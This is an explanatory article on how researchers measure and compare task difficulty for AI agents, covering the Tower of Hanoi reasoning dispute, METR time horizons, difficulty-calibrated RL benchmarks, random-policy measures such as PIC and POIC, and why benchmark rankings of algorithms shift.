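| Category | Fall for o3-mini (%) | Fall for DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9 | 61.8 |
| Graphs | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Geometry | 33.1 | 11.8 |
| Algorithms | 25.6 | 27.9 |

Stojanovski and colleagues call this a difficulty cliff, but two settings can't show whether performance drops suddenly or declines steadily. The rows are also hard to compare because each task has its own easy and hard values, and the step between them may simply be larger in the code tasks.

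In one training experiment, a small model learned to spell words backwards. One version began with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones when its performance passed 70%, while the other practised on all lengths from the start. The first version learned faster and ended up better even on the longest words. In some of the harder attacker-defender games, however, starting with easier problems disrupted later learning.

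### Tower of Hanoi: accuracy against the number of disks

A dispute in 2025 was about what a size setting measures. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk cannot sit on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the n − 1 disks above it to the third peg, then move them back on top afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks require at least 2^n − 1 moves.

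Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked language models to list every move. They collected 25 answers from each model at each size and checked the moves with a simulator. Models could use up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for their working and answer.

| Disks | Fewest moves | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning version was almost always right |
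| 7 | 127 | Reasoning models began to fail |
| 8 | 255 | DeepSeek-R1 was right 18.2% of the time; first errors typically came around move 40 |
| 9 | 511 | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed |
| 10 | 1,023 | First errors typically came within about 100 moves |
| 12 | 4,095 | Claude's first errors came before move 50 |

The models also began to write shorter reasoning as the problems neared the size where they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' reasoning has a limit that more computing time would not remove.

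### Output limits and small errors

Critics replied that the longest solutions might not fit into an answer. If a move takes ten tokens, the full list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the list for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the output limit. The instructions also told models to include complete lists of moves in their working, so even the 12-disk list might not fit twice. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 in a revised version of the paper. The output limit can explain failures at the largest sizes but not where the decline began, because the models were already failing at eight disks, where two copies of the list would need only about 5,000 tokens.

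A small error rate per move explains more of the decline. By the p^n formula, an accuracy of 18.2% over 255 moves corresponds to about 99.3% per move. At that rate, a model would solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles, 3% of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disk puzzles. A graph of accuracy against disks would show a collapse, even though the model was equally reliable at every move. Plotting accuracy against moves would make the decline look much more gradual.

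Shojaee and colleagues tested one source of such errors. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. They had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, and it still failed at eight disks. Without randomness, however, repeated answers are nearly identical, so the test amounts to about one attempt at each size, and a model that succeeds 18% of the time will usually fail a single attempt.

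A constant error rate per move doesn't fit everything in the table either. Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the two counts should have been about the same.

### Writing a program instead of listing the moves

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which models had to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than list all 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models did so with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

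In this version, the number of disks barely affects the difficulty, because the same few lines of code work for any number. The test therefore shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out move by move. Shojaee and colleagues object that the models' training data probably includes well-known programs like this one, and that they wanted to measure step-by-step reasoning.

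Their results suggest that execution was the weak point. Accuracy did not improve when they put the method in the question, so that the model only had to follow it. They found the same with Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. Adding disks mostly tests the ability to carry out a plan, which is a separate skill from finding one.

The *Comment* also argues that a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one. A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi without searching by moving the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only other legal move in between. A puzzle with a shorter solution can be harder if the player has to search for each move. Shojaee and colleagues likewise warn against comparing sizes between puzzles, and say they use size mainly to follow a model's behaviour within a single puzzle.

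### River crossings with no solution

In the river-crossing puzzle, n actors and their n agents share a boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more.

Six or more pairs cannot cross with a three-person boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the original experiments nevertheless asked models to solve such cases. A score of zero on these cases does not measure the models' ability, just as an agent's failure to lift an impossibly heavy pendulum does not measure its skill.

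Shojaee and colleagues dropped these sizes but kept their conclusion, because most models already failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, far fewer than the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi solutions that the same models could write. The researchers suggest that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle during training.

The feasible sizes still make a poor difficulty scale because the boat's capacity increases along with the number of pairs. The fewest crossings for two, three, four and five pairs are 5, 11, 9 and 11, so the solution gets shorter from three pairs to four. Varying only the number of pairs would require using the same boat throughout, and a two-person boat can't get more than three pairs across.

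All of these results come from models released by mid-2025, so they don't show where a current model would fail.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. Using a varied set of tasks, it finds the length at which a model's success rate falls to a given level. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. This length refers to human working time, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

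METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks, it has to rely on estimates. Each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time. The standard curve can be written as

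P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Horizons on software tasks doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Growth then seemed to speed up. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

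Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Horizons from before and after the January update are not strictly comparable because they come from different sets of tasks, and METR (2026) noted that the choice of tasks defines what the horizon measures. METR had to add tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. By May 2026, it considered any horizon above 16 hours on the previous set unreliable.

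### Length across tasks and length within a task

METR's tasks have no adjustable length, so a four-hour task is a different task from a two-hour one and may need more knowledge, involve more uncertainty or simply contain more work. Lower success on longer tasks therefore doesn't show that length causes the failures. In the sorting task, by contrast, adding numbers to the list changes little except its length.

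Tasks of similar length also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at that length therefore mostly reflects which tasks suit the model, rather than an even chance of success on each task.

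METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this standard, a large Tower of Hanoi is not really a long task, although 15 disks would take a person about nine hours at one move a second. The position halfway through is known in advance, so two people could work on the two halves at once, and each half can be split again in the same way.

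Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people do not correspond to equal increases in its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

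The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to account for this. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the growth rate is unaffected. The growth rate would change if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test whether they were.

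Uncertainty is greatest at the top of the scale, where there are few tasks. Cotra points out that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates at the top also depend more on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

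A horizon measured on one kind of work may not hold for another. The November update added tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

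In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, which estimates horizons from other benchmark scores. But the companies' tasks also differ from METR's in content, how clearly they are specified and how the results are judged, so two tasks that both take a person eight hours need not be equally hard for a model.

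## How the difficulty of a setting is measured

A setting's value shows how far a designer has changed a task, but not how much harder the task has become. Different settings also have different units, such as scrambling turns for a Rubik's Cube and degrees of rotation for a camera. Researchers therefore have to estimate difficulty separately, from the scores of trained or untrained agents or from the mathematics of the task.

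### Levels calibrated on trained agents

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 Atari-like games with software-generated levels. Each game has an easy and a hard setting. The team calibrated the games so that ordinary agents make significant progress in 200 million steps, and recommends 25 million for the easy setting. With PPO, the shorter run on the easy setting cuts training time on a graphics card from about 24 hours to three.

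The factor of eight is the ratio of two training budgets, so it does not mean that easy levels are an eighth as hard. Levels within each setting also vary widely in difficulty.

Raw scores from the two settings are not comparable. In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds, the highest score is 13 at the easy setting and 20 at the hard one. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale each score R to

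(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen and R_max is roughly the best achievable score. A score of 13 in Miner becomes 1 at the easy setting and 0.62 at the hard one. For two games nobody knew the best practical score, so the team used what PPO achieved after eight billion steps. The scale for those games therefore depends on one algorithm.

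How hard a level is to learn also depends on which other levels the agent practises on. In eight of the games, PPO trained on only a single, selected hard level earned no reward in 200 million steps. With a varied set of levels, an agent can find its first rewards on the easier ones.

### Three levels of safe control

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents eight MuJoCo tasks for safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns rewards while keeping a separate cost below a limit. For example, touching an obstacle adds to the cost. Each task has three levels. The team designed the first level so that most existing methods could learn it reasonably well, and the third to leave room for improvement.

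The table shows the rewards for two methods after 500 million steps, averaged over ten runs. PPOLag adjusts the weight on costs during training, and P3O increases a penalty while the agent is over the cost limit. Both methods stayed within the limit in every case shown, except at level 1 of Point Goal, where P3O exceeded it by 0.2.

| Task | Setting at levels 1, 2 and 3 | P3O's reward | PPOLag's reward |
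|---|---|---|---|
| Spider Lift | 2, 3 and 4 of the robot's six feet must stay off the ground | 16.6, 13.6, 0.1 | 15.5, 4.9, 0.0 |
| Walker Pathway | Gaps between hazards of up to 6, 4 and 2 metres | 9,137, 7,461, 2,098 | 8,974, 6,823, 2,076 |
| Humanoid Velocity | Speed limit of 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 metres per second | 1,626, 1,786, 856 | 2,443, 1,594, 844 |
| Reacher Reach | 4, 7 and 10 hazards around a robot arm | 98.6, 139.3, 47.5 | 100.2, 66.6, 18.5 |
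| Point Goal | 12 hazard zones; 8 zones and 8 solid obstacles; 12 zones and 8 obstacles | 33.6, 64.1, 56.0 | 34.3, 16.7, 7.0 |

PPOLag's reward falls with each increase in level, but P3O gets more reward at level 2 than at level 1 in three of the five tasks. Whether level 2 is harder than level 1 therefore depends on the method, as does the point at which Spider Lift becomes difficult. In that task, PPOLag loses most of its reward when a third foot has to stay up, while P3O keeps most of its reward until a fourth does.

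A lower reward does not always mean a harder task. In Humanoid Velocity, the walking robot earns much of its reward for moving forward, so a stricter speed limit lowers the best possible reward.

Measured difficulty also depends on how the agents are tuned. In Point Push, where the agent pushes a block to a goal, three methods earned rewards of 25 to 34 at level 1. Narrowing PPO's clipping band from 0.3 to 0.1 raised all three above 80. A difficulty scale calibrated on the agents before this change would have rated the level much harder, and any such scale goes out of date as methods improve.

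*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), which studies language models that work through a command line, similarly objects that a success rate from one model measures that model's weaknesses, since models trained on different data can have different ones. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) try to predict difficulty before any agent attempts the task. Across 17 benchmarks for AI agents, they found that token-level entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about each next piece of text, helped predict difficulty. A large gap between predicted and observed difficulty can also expose a faulty task, such as one that is infeasible or whose answers have leaked into training data.

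### Guessing a network's weights at random

One way to avoid favouring a learning algorithm is not to train at all. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured how often an untrained network plays well by luck. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a small network, with no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, or two such layers.
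2. Draw every weight at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Play 20 episodes with those weights and record the scores.
4. Repeat with 10,000 sets of weights for each of the three designs, then compare the distributions of scores.

If a share p of randomly guessed networks solves a task, finding one that does takes 1/p guesses on average. In CartPole, more than 3% of the networks without a hidden layer solved the task, so finding one takes at most about 33 guesses on average. Oller and colleagues concluded that CartPole is too easy to test sophisticated algorithms well.

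| Gym task | Average score that counts as solved | Best random network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 90 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 |

The whole distribution of scores is more informative than the best score. In CartPole, the average scores rise smoothly from the worst network to the best, so a learner can improve through small changes to its weights. In MountainCar, most networks get the minimum score, so a learner has no indication of which way to change its weights.

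An experimenter could guess networks at random for each pole length or grid width and estimate p, the probability that a guess solves the task. Plotting 1/p, the average number of guesses needed, would then show how difficulty changes with the setting. But 10,000 guesses are too few to estimate a p far below 1 in 10,000. If none of them succeeds, the task might need 30,000 guesses on average, or 30 billion.

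The measured difficulty also depends on the network. Adding a bias, a constant input to each unit, lowered the best score on continuous MountainCar from 96.1 to 74.2, so none of the networks with a bias solved it. Oller and colleagues left open how well the method predicts the performance of real learning algorithms.

### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, condensed the scores of random networks into one number. Policy information capacity (PIC) measures how much an agent's weights reveal about its return:

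PIC = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ)].

R is the return, Θ is the set of weights, and H is entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as outcomes become more varied. The first term is the entropy of returns pooled across all the random networks. The second is the entropy of a single network's returns, averaged over the networks.

Suppose half of all networks always win and the other half always lose. The overall result is as uncertain as a coin toss, but each network's result is certain, so PIC is 1 bit. If every network instead wins half its games by luck, the overall result and each network's result both have 1 bit of uncertainty. PIC is then zero, because changing the weights doesn't change the chance of winning. If one network in 1,000 always wins and the rest always lose, PIC is about 0.011 bits. A low PIC is therefore meant to indicate a hard task.

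PIC also counts variety among bad returns. A second version, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the return with a yes-or-no outcome. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability e^((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the best return and η controls how quickly the probability falls as r drops below r_max. η is set to the value that gives the highest POIC.

In a toy task with a single reward, POIC fell from 0.087 to 0.062 and then 0.049 as the reward was delayed from one step to two and then three. Furuta and colleagues then tested 12 tasks from Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, running 56,000 random networks for 1,000 episodes each, and compared the results with the average scores of many trained agents. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the random networks' returns. PIC also did worse than POIC.

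The correlation shows that POIC can replace a compute-intensive set of training runs. But the team tested POIC against those runs, so the evidence for it still depends on which algorithms they trained.

### Robot arms in the wrong order

Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested both measures on tasks they could rank by difficulty in advance. A robot arm had to reach a random target within 50 steps. The arm had one link of 1.00 metre, one link of 1.65 metres, or two links totalling 1.65 metres.

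Each arm had two versions of the reward. The dense version penalised the squared distance to the target and the effort at every step. The sparse version gave 0 within 5 cm of the target and −1 everywhere else.

The same error in a joint's angle causes a larger error at the tip of a longer arm. The short arm's joint can be off by about 2.9 degrees and still keep the tip within 5 cm of the target, while the long arm's can be off by only 1.7. A second link adds another joint to coordinate. Nkhumise and colleagues therefore expected the short arm to be easiest and the two-link arm hardest. They also expected dense rewards to be easier than sparse ones.

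SAC's learning curves confirmed this order. SAC could not learn the two-link task with sparse rewards unless it used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at a different target.

The team then ran 10,000 random networks for 500 episodes each. Higher values should mean easier tasks.

| Reward | Arm | PIC | POIC (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1.00 m | 4.005 | 2.628 |
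| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 4.105 |
| Dense | Two links | 4.200 | 0.725 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.00 m | 0.085 | 1.958 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 1.197 |
| Sparse | Two links | 0.046 | 0.946 |

PIC and POIC both order the three arms correctly by difficulty when rewards are sparse. With dense rewards, PIC reverses the order, and POIC rates the long one-link arm as easier than the short one. POIC also rates the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although SAC failed at the sparse version without help.

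Nkhumise and colleagues suggest two causes. Good policies may be so rare that random weights hardly ever come near them, and an untrained network does not explore as a learner would. Their results did not change when they tried other network designs and weight distributions.

The method of estimating PIC may also have contributed. It sorted returns into 100,000 bins but used only 500 episodes per network. The measured entropy of a single network's returns was therefore at most ln 500, or 6.2, however widely they varied, while the entropy of all the returns together could be as high as ln 100,000, or 11.5. PIC could thus come out at about 5 even if the weights had no effect. Sparse returns largely avoid this problem because they have only 51 possible values, from −50 to 0. That would help explain why PIC is about 50 to 90 times higher with dense rewards, and why its order is wrong only with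 dense rewards.

Each of the three proposed remedies has a drawback. Building useful movements into the random networks makes the result depend on which movements the designer chose. Measuring PIC repeatedly during training makes the result depend on the learning algorithm. Measuring how far random policies are from the best one requires knowing the best policy.

### Diameter and suboptimality gaps

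When a task is small enough to list every state and action, its difficulty can be calculated without running an agent. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* introduced Colosseum, a software package that computes three such tabular measures:

- The diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, with the best policy for that journey.
- The sum of the reciprocals of the suboptimality gaps adds up 1/Δ over the wrong actions, so it grows when wrong actions are nearly as good as the best one.
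- The environmental value norm measures how much chance affects the value of the next state. It is zero in a task without randomness.

Without holes or slipping, Frozen Lake has a diameter of 6 on a 4×4 grid and 14 on an 8×8 grid. If each move on the smaller grid failed half the time and left the player in place, the diameter would rise to 12. By this measure, raising the failure probability, a continuous setting, would add almost as much difficulty as doubling the grid's side length. However, the diameter doesn't depend on rewards, so it stays the same if the designer moves the goal next to the start.

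The sum of reciprocals, by contrast, reflects how hard it is to tell similar actions apart, not how bad a mistake is. In Frozen Lake with γ = 0.99, a step away from the goal therefore adds about 50 to the sum, while a step into a hole adds only about 1. Neither measure is practical if the software cannot list the states. According to Conserva and colleagues, just recording which states the software had already visited could take more than 30 gigabytes for a game with 100 million states.

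### The effective horizon

In the worst case, an agent with A actions and a horizon of T steps has to try nearly all A^T sequences of actions. Most games are much easier than that. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how much easier, using a simple algorithm:

1. Try every sequence of k actions from the current state.
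2. After each sequence, finish the episode with random moves. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, then repeat the process from the next state.

The effective horizon is H = k + log_A m, where A is the number of actions, k is how many steps the algorithm looks ahead, and m is how many random endings it plays for each sequence of k actions. The values of k and m are chosen so that the algorithm finds the best policy at least half the time with the fewest samples. It then needs T²A^H steps, where T is the episode length, so the exponent is H instead of T. With four actions, looking one step ahead and playing 64 random endings gives H = 1 + log_4 64 = 4.

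If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns a reward, H is small and hardly grows with T. It stays small even if all these rewards arrive at the end, because finishing the episode with random actions still collects them. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about 10^25 steps for that game, whereas PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

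Laidlaw and colleagues tabulated 155 short tasks from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would earn the most on average if all later moves were random. PPO solved 80 of these 104, but only 15 of the other 51. Deep Sea falls into the harder group once the grid is at least 12 cells wide, because the penalty for first moving right is then larger than the average reward from moving randomly afterward.

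Among the tasks that PPO solved, the predicted and actual numbers of steps had a rank correlation of 0.81, although the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 31. DQN's results had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's, and a bound based on how long random play takes to visit everything had a correlation of 0.35.

The effective horizon applies only to deterministic tasks with discrete actions, which excludes the standard MuJoCo robot tasks. It also requires a full tabular model of the task, and it does not account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

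### Tabular measures and deep agents

Agents can lose most of their score when a scene is repainted or the camera is moved, but these changes do not affect the diameter, the gaps or the effective horizon. Conserva and colleagues built the Pharos library to test how much this omission matters. They compared pictures with lists of numbers across versions of grid worlds, Frozen Lake, Freeway and Breakout that differed in size, speed or randomness.

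They then fitted a formula that predicts DQN's regret from the effective horizon, the gaps, the diameter, the type of game and the form of the input. R² is the share of the variation in regret that such a formula accounts for.

| Data used for the formula | R² |
|---|---|
| All tasks and both forms of input | 0.09 |
| Pictures only | 0.3 |
| Lists of numbers only | 0.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.96 |
| Breakout | 0.92 |
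| Freeway | 0.67 |
| Grid worlds | 0.42 |

A single formula for all the games explained almost none of the variation. In Freeway, only the form of the input had a statistically significant effect, so the measures contributed little to the 0.67.

The high figure for Frozen Lake is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula has five adjustable numbers and the results list only 12 combinations of size, randomness and input. The input also had no significant effect in the fit, even though DQN's reported returns were at most 0.01 with pictures and at least 0.71 with lists.

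These results do not directly contradict the correlation of 0.81. Laidlaw and colleagues ranked very different games, with up to tens of millions of states, and left out those PPO could not solve. Conserva and colleagues mostly compared versions of the same few games, some with added randomness. A measure can separate an easy game from a hard one without detecting the effect of a slightly longer lane in Freeway.

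### Putting physics and size on one scale

Several of these measures can express a change in physics and a change in size in the same unit, but each requires an assumption.

| Measure | Common unit | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of trained agents | Loss of rescaled score, or extra training | The chosen agents and their tuning suit both changes equally well |
| Random weight guessing | Expected number of guesses | Luck is a fair guide to learning, and a larger input does not distort the result by adding weights |
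| PIC and POIC | Information | Random networks resemble the policies that a learner passes through |
| Diameter | Steps | Reaching distant states is the main obstacle |
| Effective horizon | Predicted training steps | The task has no randomness, and reuse of knowledge between states does not matter |

Comparisons based on the effective horizon should use the predicted number of steps, T²A^H, instead of H. When H is 5, there are 32 possible action sequences with two actions but about 1.9 million with 18, so comparing H alone would miss much of the effect of a setting that adds actions.

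Regret and human completion time can also measure difficulty for both continuous physics settings and discrete problem sizes. Calculating regret requires knowing the best policy, and using human completion time means assuming that whatever slows people down is also hard for agents.

The choice of measure matters for the robot arms, where arm length is a continuous setting and the number of links is a problem size. With sparse rewards, PIC falls by 16% when the arm gets longer and by a further 35% when it gains a second link, while POIC falls by 39% and then 21%. By PIC, the second link therefore adds more difficulty than the extra length, but POIC gives the opposite ranking. SAC's results fit the PIC ranking, since it learned both one-link tasks but not the two-link one.

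## What a test across difficulty settings can show

Suppose two methods learn to cross mazes of adjustable width. Method A solves every maze up to width 20 and none wider. Method B solves 70% of mazes at every width. An experimenter tests both methods at widths 10, 12, 14 and so on, then averages the results.

| Widest maze in the sweep | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 70% |
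| 22 | 86% | 70% |
| 24 | 75% | 70% |
| 26 | 67% | 70% |
| 30 | 55% | 70% |

A has the higher average until the sweep reaches 26. The methods are the same in every row, so the designer's choice of range decides the winner. Spacing also matters. A averages 75% over widths 5, 10, 20 and 40, but 50% over widths 10, 20, 40 and 80. If the designer instead reports the largest width that each method solves, the result depends on the definition of "solved". B has no upper limit if "solved" means half of the mazes, but solves no width if it means 80%.

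The two difficulty curves avoid this problem by showing that A is better up to a width of 20 and B is better above it, so someone who knows the width of their own mazes can choose between them. An experimenter should report the whole curve, and give an average only with the range of difficulty settings it covers.

### Different tests, different winners

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how often the choice of datasets changes which algorithm wins. They trained ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, then drew thousands of random subsets from 57 continuous-control datasets. With 10 to 15 datasets, about as many as some well-known papers used, the winner on the subset differed from the winner on the full collection roughly 20–25% of the time. With 25 datasets, this fell to about 10%. For each of three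 algorithms, the team could also find a subset on which it came first.

Rankings can also reverse when the set of benchmarks changes. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) compared DQN with its successor Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games and found that their ranking depended on the subset. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared nine ways of training a language model. Different methods came first in a summary of six mostly mathematical benchmarks and in a balanced summary of 12, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.33.

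### Three versions of Hopper

Even tasks with the same name can rank algorithms differently. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained agents on three versions of Hopper, the one-legged robot:

- The Gym version rewards the robot for staying upright and moving forward, and ends the episode when it falls.
- A modified Gym version lets the episode continue after a fall.
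- The DeepMind Control version gives the robot an extra joint, limits the reward to between 0 and 1 per step, and always runs for 1,000 steps. A fallen robot earns nothing until it gets up, which makes the reward sparser.

One study compared SAC with MBPO and ALM, two model-based algorithms, which learn to predict how the environment will respond. In the Gym version, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. In the DeepMind Control version, they earned no reward at all, while SAC earned some. The results cover 30 training runs, and moderate tuning of the two model-based algorithms did not fix this failure.

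Letting episodes continue after a fall explains only part of the reversal. It lowered MBPO's scores, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. A newer model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well in the DeepMind Control version, so model-based learning in general is not the cause. The extra joint and the different reward remain possible causes, and the study did not vary them separately.

The team also tested DIAYN, which learns a set of distinct behaviours without any reward. In the original experiments, a fall ended the episode, and this rule helped the robot learn a variety of movements, as the algorithm's designers intended. In the DeepMind Control version, which doesn't have this rule, the robot mostly dropped into a different fixed pose for each "skill", because poses are easy to tell apart.

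Voelcker and colleagues conclude that a label such as "legged robot" does not identify what a benchmark tests. They want researchers to justify their choice of benchmark by measurable properties, such as the effective horizon, and to discuss in their papers how the benchmark influences the design of the algorithm.

### Whether the field needs a ranking

Vinitsky's blog post *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (August 2026) argues that researchers still rely on variants of PPO after about a decade because the field has no agreed way to turn benchmark results into a ranking, even though better algorithms probably exist. When a paper reports Atari scores, readers want to know whether the improvement will carry over to some other problem, which the paper does not specify. Few care about the scores themselves. Readers therefore take the idea from a paper and ignore its results,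 and they keep using PPO because it has already worked in games, robotics and language models.

Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks and keeping the changes that improve the results under a fixed ranking rule. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) offers one possible rule, which estimates each algorithm's probability of winning from all its rankings across a set of benchmarks. Vinitsky concedes that the benchmarks might not resemble the problems people care about, and that fast simulators favour algorithms that need many environment steps but little computation per step.

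Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a general ranking of algorithms can almost never be established, because nobody has defined the set of problems it should cover, and even a defined set would be too large to test. They expect that an explanation of why an algorithm fails will apply to new problems better than the algorithm's rank will. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a similar case for what they call scientific testing. In one example, they measured how close several exploration methods came to the best policy in every state of a small grid, and found that restarting the agent in rarely visited states improved its policy across the whole grid. Of 144 empirical papers from a 2022 conference, 91% compared performance on benchmarks, but only 35% included an explanatory experiment.

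The evidence from Omi and colleagues supports the reply. In their study, which is close to the large-scale comparison that Vinitsky asks for, the algorithm ACT came first overall in continuous control. Other algorithms led on some groups of tasks, so the overall winner would often have been the wrong choice.

Even with an explanation, a team with a new robot still has to pick an algorithm. Difficulty curves can help if the team knows where its own task falls on the scale. For example, an agent that forgets a cue after 30 steps is a poor choice for a task that requires remembering one for 100. But few curves exist for the properties of real tasks, and many teams could not say where their task falls, so PPO's track record may remain the more useful guide for now.

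### Scores at the floor or ceiling

If two agents both score 0%, or both score 100%, the test cannot show which is better. This is a bigger problem with discrete problem sizes, because the whole useful range may span only one or two steps. The Jumanji agent solved 83% of 4×4 cubes after three scrambling turns and none after five, so four turns is the only setting left to test between them. With a continuous setting, the designer can test as many intermediate values as necessary.

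A pilot run over a wide range of difficulty shows where scores start to fall and where they reach zero, and most of the test settings should lie between those points. Patterson and colleagues also recommend including a random policy and, where possible, an "oracle" with information the agent lacks. Their scores mark the floor and the ceiling. If no intermediate size exists, a second setting, such as the number of moves allowed or the reliability of each move, can provide finer steps.

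A limit on episode length can create an artificial floor on scores. In MountainCar the agent loses a point at every step, so a limit of 200 steps means no episode can score below −200. Patterson and colleagues trained one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made its average look better and its runs look more alike, because they cut off the worst results.

Language-model benchmarks can have a less obvious ceiling. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training on a benchmark's training problems raised scores nearly as much as training on the test problems. This leaves little room for such a benchmark to show that one method generalises better than another.

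### Infeasible instances

Both kinds of setting can produce instances that cannot be solved, such as the capped pendulum and the river crossings with six or more pairs. The risk is greater with continuous settings, because a task can become physically impossible without looking any different. With problem sizes, the designer can often build each instance from a known solution or prove that a solution exists.

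A fixed limit on episode length can also make large instances impossible to solve. Crossing a frozen lake of width w takes at least 2(w − 1) moves, so with a limit of 100 moves, no agent can cross a lake wider than 51 squares. The limit should therefore grow with the size of the lake.

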